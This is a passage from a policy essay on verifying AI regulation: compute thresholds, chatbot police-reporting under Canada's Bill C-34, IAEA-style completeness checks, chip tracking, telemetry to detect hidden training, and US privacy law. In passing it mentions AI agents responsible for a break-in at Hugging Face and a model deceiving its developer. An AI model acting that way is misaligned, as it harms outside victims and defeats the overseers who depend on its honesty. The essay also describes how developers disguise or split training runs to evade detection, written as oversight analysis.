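If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, a single training run would have used about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the American threshold. At 35%, it would have used about 9.1 × 10^25, slightly below. The provider can't tell from the bill alone whether the run crossed the threshold, but it could measure the chips' power draw to estimate how heavily they were used, or ask the customer. A customer who rented 2,500 of the same chips for 60 days can't have exceeded 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can exclude that customer without further checks.

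A law could set its threshold at the maximum on the bill. It would then capture some customers who didn't train a large model, and the provider would have to ask them a question or two but wouldn't have to measure their work. This seems better than asking the provider to judge what a model can do. This threshold wouldn't solve the problem of a customer who divides a training run among several providers.

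*Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers four roles that would require them to learn different amounts about their customers. As securers, they would protect models and data centres from theft, without necessarily sending the state any information about customers. As record keepers, they would store customers' identities and the usage data that can distinguish training a model from running one.

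Providers would act as verifiers, checking whether customers had told the truth. They would need little access to check a declared compute total against a bill, but to check that a developer left dangerous biological data out of its training set, they would need the data itself or a technical method that can prove the claim without revealing the data. Providers would also act as enforcers, restricting or cutting off customers that broke the rules. The authority would then rely on the same company to spot the violation and impose the penalty, and a mistake by that company could halt a training run that cost $100 million.

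Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models, so a rule that required customers to explain their training plans would give these companies information about their competitors. A small start-up might reasonably prefer to send its plans to a government office instead. Customers could also move to foreign providers, which is why Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt compatible rules.

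### The messages before the shooting

Most chatbot users are private individuals, unlike large cloud customers, which are mostly companies. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that she had sent ChatGPT concerning messages the previous June and that OpenAI told the police about them only after the shooting. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had flagged the conversations and failed to warn police.

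If OpenAI had reported the messages in June, police would have had about eight months to look into them. That is a strong reason to ask why the company kept the information to itself, though it doesn't show that police could have prevented the killings. The journalist Maria Cheng reports that public pressure on the Canadian government to act increased after OpenAI acknowledged that it had not reported the messages. The blogger arcanistzed writes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that OpenAI later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. In its lawsuit, the province disputes that OpenAI ever made the promised reforms.

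The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI allegedly knew, not what it should have looked for. If the province wins, some companies might report more of the conversations they flag, while others might flag fewer, since a conversation nobody has noticed is harder to use against them in court.

Two other disputes continued in the autumn. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI is challenging that order, according to an October report by The Canadian Press. Such an order at least follows a known event and concerns a particular company's documents, unlike a duty to search all chatbot users for the next attacker.

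### Canada's proposed law

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on June 10, 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and large chatbot services. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed it but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee in late November, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

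The bill as introduced requires the new commission to publish guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and what it should send. The bill doesn't directly order companies to notify the police. The guidelines would apply when content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A suspicion of a risk is a low threshold, but the commission must consider privacy and freedom of expression and could recommend that companies report only urgent cases.

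Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use to decide whether to notify police, how often they notified them, which agencies they told and in what circumstances. These plans must not contain personal information, and the published versions must leave out the circumstances of individual notifications. This duty is much closer to ordinary incident reporting. The commission could learn that a company referred 400 users to the police in a year and ask why, without learning who they were. The law professor Michael Geist had argued in March for starting with legislation of this kind, focused on full disclosure of companies' safety policies and how they enforce them.

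Under Section 12 of the bill, companies likewise do not have to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations may require technology that stops people uploading child sexual abuse material. But Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. Complying with Section 51 therefore requires checking every message for such statements.

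Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes this objection in an opinion article for the Epoch Times. He argues that companies will have to monitor everything, and that unclear duties combined with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push them to send false alarms to the police. He also worries that people will avoid legitimate conversations about crime, extremism or mental health. He gives no evidence of how large that effect would be, but someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts could easily avoid mentioning them for fear of a police visit.

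The monitoring objection needs qualifying because a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. It could interrupt the conversation and display a crisis line without alerting an employee or adding the user to a list. Neilson also suggests that the crisis service might be the RCMP, but Section 51 directs the user to the service and does not send the service a copy of the conversation.

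The records the company keeps afterwards matter more. Section 25 requires it to keep those needed to determine whether it is complying with the law, and these might well include records of the interruptions. Once the company has a record that a named user threatened to kill someone, it can hardly say that it didn't know. The commission's guidelines would then set out when to contact the police. An automated safety check can therefore lead to a police report, even though the bill imposes no general duty to search for dangerous people.

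Neilson's warning about over-reporting is plausible for the same reason, even though the police guidelines aren't on the bill's list of duties for chatbot companies. A company's lawyers are likely to follow official guidelines whether or not they are binding. Section 52 also allows regulations to require further measures when a user expresses an intention to kill, so the government might be able to make the recommendation binding without passing another statute.

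The bill gives chatbot users less protection than people who message one another. It exempts private messaging features on social media and other online services from its duties, but not chatbots. If someone tells a friend in a private message that they want to kill their boss, the platform has no duty under the bill to respond, but a chatbot company must have a system that reacts when a user tells its chatbot the same thing. The distinction can be defended because the company's own product answers the message and might encourage the user, but many people will regard both conversations as private.

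### Why reporting a person is different

An incident report describes what a company's system did. Engineers can check it against their logs, and an official who decides the event wasn't serious can close the file. A report about a user often predicts what a person will do, based on words that could also come from someone writing crime fiction. If the prediction is wrong, the user may have to explain a private conversation to armed police officers. The user might never find out what the company sent.

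A company also has different incentives when it reports on a user than when it reports on itself. It has reason to play down its own failures, because a report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. When it reports a user, it avoids blame for staying silent, while the user bears most of the harm if the report is mistaken. A penalty for failing to report may correct a company's reluctance to disclose its own accidents, but it also gives the company more reason to report users too readily.

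False alarms can also far outnumber real threats, even with an accurate detector. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 10 of them intend to kill someone and mention it. If software flagged nine of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, more than 1,100 for each real threat it caught.

Human reviewers can reduce this number by reading the flagged conversations before any reports reach the police. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep all nine real cases, the police receive about 109 reports. But the company's staff will have read the private conversations of 10,000 people who intended no harm, so counting only police reports would understate how much surveillance the system involves.

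Supporters of a duty to warn can point to professions that already have one. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty covers dangers the therapist recognised and those the therapist should have recognised by the standards of the profession. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a chatbot company would apply the duty to millions of strangers, mostly through software.

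A law could limit mandatory reports to cases where an employee has already read the conversation and believes it contains a specific, imminent threat to someone's life. The company would send the relevant passage instead of the whole account history, and would tell the user afterwards unless doing so would endanger someone or harm an investigation. The rule would miss threats that no employee had read, and a company could still reduce its obligations by reviewing less. Whether it would have covered the messages of June 2025 depends on what they contained and who at OpenAI read them.

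## How anyone would know that a declaration is complete

If a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, the regulator can check the figure by asking for the chip records and repeating the calculation. But checking that report, however thoroughly, won't reveal a second training run that the developer didn't report. Similarly, a state office that receives no incident reports all year can't tell whether there were no incidents or developers failed to report them.

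Nuclear inspectors call a declaration *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the rules require. For decades they checked correctness carefully and mostly took completeness for granted.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't using them to make weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the amounts on site with the country's accounts. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reforms in the 1990s, writes in an article for the IAEA (2003) that this system was reliable for declared material. The agency had the right to look for undeclared material but little ability to find it, and inspectors tacitly assumed that a country's first declaration was complete.

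After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors went to Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre. They quickly found most of the declared material, and Iraqi staff helped them measure it, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq had buried some highly enriched uranium in farmland during the bombing, but officials readily revealed where. During the second inspection, however, Iraqis removed material after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. According to an IAEA report from that year, the team concluded, partly from photographs, that Iraq had an undeclared uranium enrichment programme. Much of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings Iraq had never declared, according to a later IAEA account.

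The agency could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as using satellite images and testing dust for traces of nuclear material. Others required new legal authority, so in 1997 its board approved a model text, described in the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, that countries can add to their agreements. A country that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency then compares the country's declaration with trade journals, import records, satellite images and tips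 from other governments, and asks about anything that doesn't match.

Even with these powers, completeness is hard to establish. In 2024, 137 countries had accepted both comprehensive inspections and the Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives almost the same figures for the following year, with 75 countries in the first group and 63 in the second.

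Confirming that a declaration is complete depends heavily on the country's cooperation. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which helped inspectors through a long and difficult review of its past programme, with North Korea, which cooperated until problems appeared. He also says that the wider access can reduce the time inspectors spend at individual plants, because once the agency is confident that a country is hiding nothing, it can check some declared material less often. For example, it can check used reactor fuel once a year instead of every three months.

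AI regulators would have one of the advantages nuclear inspectors have, since only a few companies make the specialised chips, just as only a few make equipment for enriching uranium. But inspectors can find particles from enrichment years later, whereas a developer can delete the computer files left by a finished training run.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and victims

Punishing false statements is the least intrusive check, because the authority collects nothing new. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company a reason to be honest in what it files. But a company that stays silent about a training run hasn't made a false statement about it. The quarterly affirmations in the abandoned federal proposal of 2024 would have helped, because a company that left out a run would have had to state falsely that it had no further runs that quarter, although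 someone would still have had to discover that the statement was false.

An employee is the person most likely to know that a declaration is incomplete. A large training run involves people who buy chips, prepare data, schedule jobs and fix failures, and any of them could tell an official. The authority would then learn about one company from someone who already knows the facts, so it wouldn't need to watch anybody else.

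SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs may know better than anyone which runs took place and still fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law, though it wouldn't help much if the company had no duty to declare the run.

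Victims can also report incidents that a developer leaves out. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A regulator could compare developers' reports with those from hospitals, the police and hacked companies, and ask about events that appear in only one set of reports. The comparison would miss incidents with no outside victim, such as a model deceiving its developer, and incidents whose victims don't know an AI was involved, such as the false murder tip.

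### Auditors and resident assessors

An auditor can look for missing training runs much as nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium. A developer with 100,000 chips has about 218 million chip-hours available over three months, and should be able to say how many went to training, experiments, serving customers and standing idle. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, an undeclared run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, leaving almost a third of the total unexplained. A run of 10^25 would take only 3%, which a developer could easily attribute to failed experiments.

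The auditor needs the company's chip inventory, cloud bills and job schedules, but not users' conversations or model weights. The check fails if the company has chips that aren't in the inventory. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but these centre on safety documents and may not include a calculation like this.

Incidents don't add up to a known total, so an auditor can't calculate how many are missing. The auditor can only sample the logs, look for events that should have led to a report, and check how the company handled them. This brings the auditor much closer to reading what employees and customers wrote.

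An assessor who worked inside a company would see more than an annual auditor, and sooner. By attending meetings and reading internal messages, the assessor would be much more likely to hear about an undeclared run than an official who receives a form. That access would also reduce the staff's privacy, because an outsider could read their candid remarks to colleagues.

If the law let companies choose whether to admit an assessor, the arrangement wouldn't help with a developer that admitted none. Developers could also restrict an assessor's work, as OpenAI did when it chose which dates METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would cover.

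### Following the chips

To find developers that have declared nothing, a regulator could begin with a register of chip sales, which would record each advanced chip, its buyer and any later resale. If a company bought 20,000 chips and declared no training, an official could ask what the chips were for. The register would cover every buyer, including many that never train a large model, but it would not record what they used the chips for.

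The main gap in tracking new chips is the chips that makers have already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that tracking only new chips isn't enough, even if they soon outnumber the old ones. A developer needs a certain number of chips for a dangerous training run, whatever their share of the world's stock.

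Smuggling creates another gap. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require makers such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few resources for tracking smuggled chips through many companies and countries.

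One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass for one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can also cause the delay. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers of this method have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips.

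Nvidia opposes the Chip Security Act. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The company's slogan against the bill is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works. Another explainer from the group says location checks don't enable government surveillance.

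The bill doesn't require a kill switch, as its supporters say, but this only partly answers the concern about backdoors, because any feature that replies to remote messages gives hackers something to attack. As surveillance, the repeated location checks seem a small intrusion. They are continuous and need no prior event, but they reveal only the rough position of equipment in a data centre. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks's website, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the bill by July 2026 and that sources expected the Senate to include it in the annual defence bill. Because the bill concerns exports, it would do little to reveal an undeclared run in California.

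Governments can also find large data centres from outside. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale sites impossible to hide because satellites can see the buildings and grid operators can see the power use. Small sites are much harder to find. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 16,000 chips draw about 22 megawatts, but 16 chips draw only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a small restaurant kitchen. To find a site that small from electricity data, an authority would have to examine the bills of many ordinary businesses, such as bakeries and workshops, and the bills would show how much power each one used but not what it was used for.

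### Chips that record their own work

A regulator that has located a developer's chips still needs a way to check what they are being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced those weights. If a snapshot matched no declared run, the inspector would know that the declaration was incomplete.

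Chip sales would also need monitoring so that nobody could collect a large number of chips outside the system. Shavit's design exempts consumer devices and keeps models, data and training settings confidential. It is still much more demanding than a register, because it continuously collects evidence from every covered chip in case an inspector later wants it.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a simpler method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Every second, they took nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals code, data or weights. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish AI training from other work, which it did correctly 98.2% of the time. Over five further rounds, they disguised training runs and improved the program. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and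 87% on the hardest disguised cases.

Even with the better figure, an authority would carry out many unnecessary inspections. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If the authority monitored 1,000 clusters and ten were secretly training a model, the program would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 that weren't. The authority would then need more information about all 40.

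A harder problem is that the owner of a chip normally controls the software that reports these readings. A cloud company can monitor its customers because the customers don't control the underlying machines. For a developer with its own data centre, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware stops the owner from switching off or falsifying the readings. The main difficulty is building hardware that a determined owner can't tamper with. Chips already in use would also need something added to them.

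### Runs split into pieces

Banks must report large cash deposits, so some customers make several small ones instead. A developer could similarly divide a training run among accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that cloud companies could catch this.

The argument relies on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. The second is that those companies can measure each job's computing work, speed and data traffic without reading its contents. The third is that they know who their customers are. The fourth is that they share records of large jobs with each other or a regulator, possibly under code numbers instead of names. The fifth is that a developer wants to finish training within about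 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be obsolete.

Under one method, a cloud company first labels a job as possible training if it is large enough, runs fast enough, or has fast enough connections between its machines. The company then adds up the computation in each customer's labelled jobs, counting jobs that follow one another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total crosses the threshold, someone inspects the customer's work. Disguising a job doesn't make it smaller, because a developer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

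Seferis and Fist reason through the possible cases and conclude that the method works, except when the parts of a run can train almost independently. They don't test it on real cloud customers. When they wrote, the models trained with little communication between sites had at most a billion parameters, and it wasn't clear that larger ones could be trained this way. Rahman cites a newer one with 72 billion parameters, so the exception may be growing.

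The method also requires records of jobs far below the threshold. To catch a divided run of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist recommend labelling jobs from 10^24, a hundred times lower. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the records would cover jobs costing about $1.4 million or more, instead of $139 million or more. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* likewise recommends monitoring use below the threshold to detect divided runs. The records regulators use to check declarations would therefore include companies with nothing to declare.

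None of this catches a developer that owns its chips and spreads them over many small sites. Rahman estimates what that would cost if each site stayed below the strictest limit anyone has proposed. Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about $31 million of hardware, while exceeding the American threshold would take $3.8 billion. Such a run would also be so inefficient that the model would only match one trained normally with about a fifth as much compute. A developer with $3.8 billion has better options, so the American threshold looks fairly safe from this kind of evasion for now, but the European one doesn't.

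Rahman recommends whistleblower programmes, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration rules that also count a cluster's memory. Three of these would help officials find a small site, but they might still struggle to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

### Inspectors in the training hall

Treaties need stronger checks than domestic laws because rival governments won't accept each other's word. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect secret training or data centres and groups them partly by how much access they require. Satellites need little or no permission from the suspected country, while on-site inspectors need its consent.

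The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would use nearly all of these methods. Researchers at MIRI, an American nonprofit, believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is willing to do this yet.

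The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10^23. A developer would need approval before starting a run between 10^22 operations and these limits. It would have to give officials access to all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

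The 16-chip limit is meant to make a secret run too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in 18 days, so the rule on approval would still depend partly on small developers declaring their runs honestly.

In a separate post, MIRI researchers explain that they chose thresholds partly based on what governments could enforce. If 10^20 operations were enough to train a dangerous model, a single H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent that. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that the draft's definition of a cluster left a loophole for networks of small sites. The agreement already banned such networks, but the ban didn't ensure that anyone could detect them.

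Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, since these reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The checks would therefore extend beyond hardware to people, whom governments would watch because of their skills, whether or not they had broken any rule.

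They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that superintelligence built without an agreement might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also suggest narrow legal authority, shared international control and transparency. This is a reasonable answer for someone who thinks superintelligence is near and extremely dangerous, but it will persuade few others. They also weaken their case by citing as a precedent the surveillance that the US government already conducts, including of its own people.

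### How many sites

The number of places to check rises quickly as the threshold falls. The table is for a country with one million chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. For each threshold, the table gives the smallest cluster that could complete a run within 18 months and the largest number of such clusters the chips could form.

| What the authority wants to catch | Chips needed | Power | Most clusters possible |
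|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^26 operations | 5,300 | 7.4 MW | 190 |
| A run of 10^25 operations | 530 | 740 kW | 1,900 |
| A run of 10^24 operations | 53 | 74 kW | 19,000 |
| Any cluster above the draft agreement's limit | 17 | 24 kW | 59,000 |

Real numbers would be lower because most chips are in large data centres. For comparison, the IAEA carried out about 3,000 field checks at some 1,300 sites worldwide in 2024. An AI inspectorate of similar size could probably handle the first row, but it still couldn't visit all the sites in the third.

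Better algorithms would force a regulator to watch more clusters even if the law's aim stayed the same. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a past trend that Scher and colleagues also use, catching models as capable as today's 10^26 ones would mean watching up to 5,100 clusters after three years instead of 190. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), similarly finds that falling costs steadily increase the number of people and organisations with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability.

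Modified models are even harder to track. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so an authority that wanted to know about every fine-tuning of a 10^26 model would have to start in the third row of the table at best. Scher and colleagues expect that, if progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and say it would be wrong to try.

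### Limiting what inspectors learn

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can check many sites without learning much about any of them. Inspectors can't tell from a chip's temperature what a model was trained to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, cloud companies could offer "confidential computing", which would let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the code or data. The customer might prove, for example, that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations. Even the MIRI draft, which gives inspectors access to everything, bars them from taking data out of the building and requires a log of what they see.

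These methods protect trade secrets and personal data better than sending inspectors to read files. But they don't reduce the number of companies under observation. If anything, they make it easier to observe more, because checking another site takes little effort and seems harmless. They also leave doubtful cases that need a closer look. In the example with 1,000 clusters, 30 innocent owners would have to explain themselves, and some might have to show an inspector what they were training.

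A more restrained approach is to follow up inconsistencies, as the IAEA does. Each large developer could routinely report only how many chips it owns or rents and the total chip-hours it used, and the regulator would compare these figures with the developer's declared runs. If millions of chip-hours were unaccounted for, the regulator would ask for job schedules, and it would ask for access to logs only if the schedules didn't explain the gap. Reports from protected whistleblowers could prompt the same requests to developers whose totals appeared to match their declarations. This could work quite well for runs of 10^26 operations at a few large companies. An undeclared run of 10^24 operations, however, would use less than 1% of a large developer's quarterly chip-hours, and the regulator would have to look inside the data centre to find it.

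## Where constitutional and human rights law draws the line

A legislature has to authorise officials to inspect a data centre, and a court may later decide that the legislature had no power to do so. In the United States, the limits come from the constitutional amendments on searches, self-incrimination and free speech. European courts mostly ask whether an intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. The leading cases concern banks, hotels, phone companies and cartels, so applying them to AI reports takes some guesswork.

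### Bank reports and hotel registers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The closest American precedent for an AI reporting duty comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record their customers' identities, copy most cheques above $100, and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the tax service. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

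In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to copy cheques and report cash transactions. It reasoned that a bank does not conduct a search by copying cheques, because the bank is a party to the transactions and the government can see the copies only through existing legal process. The Court upheld the cash reports partly because companies "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy. It also found that the banks already had much of the information, and that any further requests to customers were limited and served the law's purpose.

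A developer reporting its own training run would have less to object to than those banks, since it isn't disclosing anyone else's affairs. A cloud company reporting a customer's run is in almost exactly the banks' position, because it earns money from the rental and already knows how many chips it supplied.

The Court judged only the reports the Treasury actually required, not everything the Act allowed it to demand. A challenge to an agency's broad power to question AI developers, such as the power in the abandoned 2024 proposal, might therefore have to wait until the agency asked for something unreasonable. The Court also declined to consider the depositors' objections to the domestic cash reports, because no depositor claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported. Two of the six justices in the majority warned in a separate opinion that significantly extending the reporting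 requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs.

On-demand inspection is harder to justify. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

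This requirement is easy to meet. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to suspect a violation. A neutral official reviews it only if the owner objects. If the police need to surprise the owner, they can get a warrant without telling the owner first. A regulator could use a subpoena to ask a developer about missing chip-hours, or get a surprise warrant if it feared the developer would delete its logs.

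Courts are more lenient about inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Little writes in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that *Patel* appears to restrict this exception. It is doubtful that frontier AI would qualify as a fifth such industry, since California's safety law took effect only in January 2026.

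The hotel owners hadn't challenged the duty to record their guests, so the Court didn't rule on it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Court had not fully addressed cases where the government "dragoons private businesses into surveillance on its behalf". For AI, the limits on such duties matter more than the limits on inspections, because a duty to keep logs on customers could affect far more people.

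### What customers can keep private

Under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still used subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no protected interest in them, because he had revealed the information to the banks in the ordinary course of business. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled.

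The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, nearly 13,000 locations in all. The Court held five to four that this was a search. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone, that the phone reveals its position without any action by its owner, and that the records gave a detailed picture of the suspect's movements.

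In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained location data from Google for phones near the scene, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The central issue, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), was whether obtaining only a few hours of data counts as a search, and the Court held six to three that it does. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The police had a warrant, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court left its validity to the lower courts.

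These cases help chatbot users more than cloud customers. A chatbot conversation can reveal more about someone than a few hours of location data, and using a chatbot is now ordinary. An appeals court had already held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people can expect privacy in emails that their provider stores. After *Chatrie*, the government would struggle to argue that users give up their privacy by typing to a company's server. Renting 50,000 chips is not part of everyday life, and the invoice shows what a company bought, so the 1976 bank case probably still governs that record.

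The law on detailed readings from chips is less certain. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect lamps for growing cannabis, and the Court held that this was a search. The program that Rahman and Tajdari tested also uses temperature, in part, to infer what a computer is doing. But *Kyllo* relied heavily on the special protection of the home, which a data centre doesn't have.

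### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, and it restricts companies only when they act as the government's agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged them and wanted access to the results. It still upheld both kinds of test because they served safety and were not mainly meant to gather evidence for prosecutions.

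Lower courts have developed several tests of their own, which Lisa Lu describes in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The Sixth Circuit asks whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government.

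Many recent cases concern child sexual abuse material. In a different *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it matched a user's files against known images, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for searching.

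The clause saying that companies needn't search protects prosecutions as well as users' privacy. If Congress required the searches, defendants could argue that the government was searching without a warrant and that courts should exclude the evidence.

Courts disagree about what investigators may do when software flags something that no person has seen. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged images attached to an email, and an investigator opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that he went beyond Google's search, because no one at the company had looked at the files. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have accepted similar warrantless checks. If a chatbot company's software flagged a conversation in California, police might need a warrant to read it unless an employee had read it first. The Ninth Circuit's rule gives a company that wants to help the police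 a reason to have its staff read more private conversations.

A law that required developers to monitor their models for incidents would make it much easier to show that the developers were acting for the government. If the monitoring covered customers' sessions, customers could claim that the government was searching their documents through the company. *Skinner* suggests that courts might still allow such monitoring for safety, but they would probably be less likely to allow it if the logs regularly went to prosecutors.

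### Reports that incriminate

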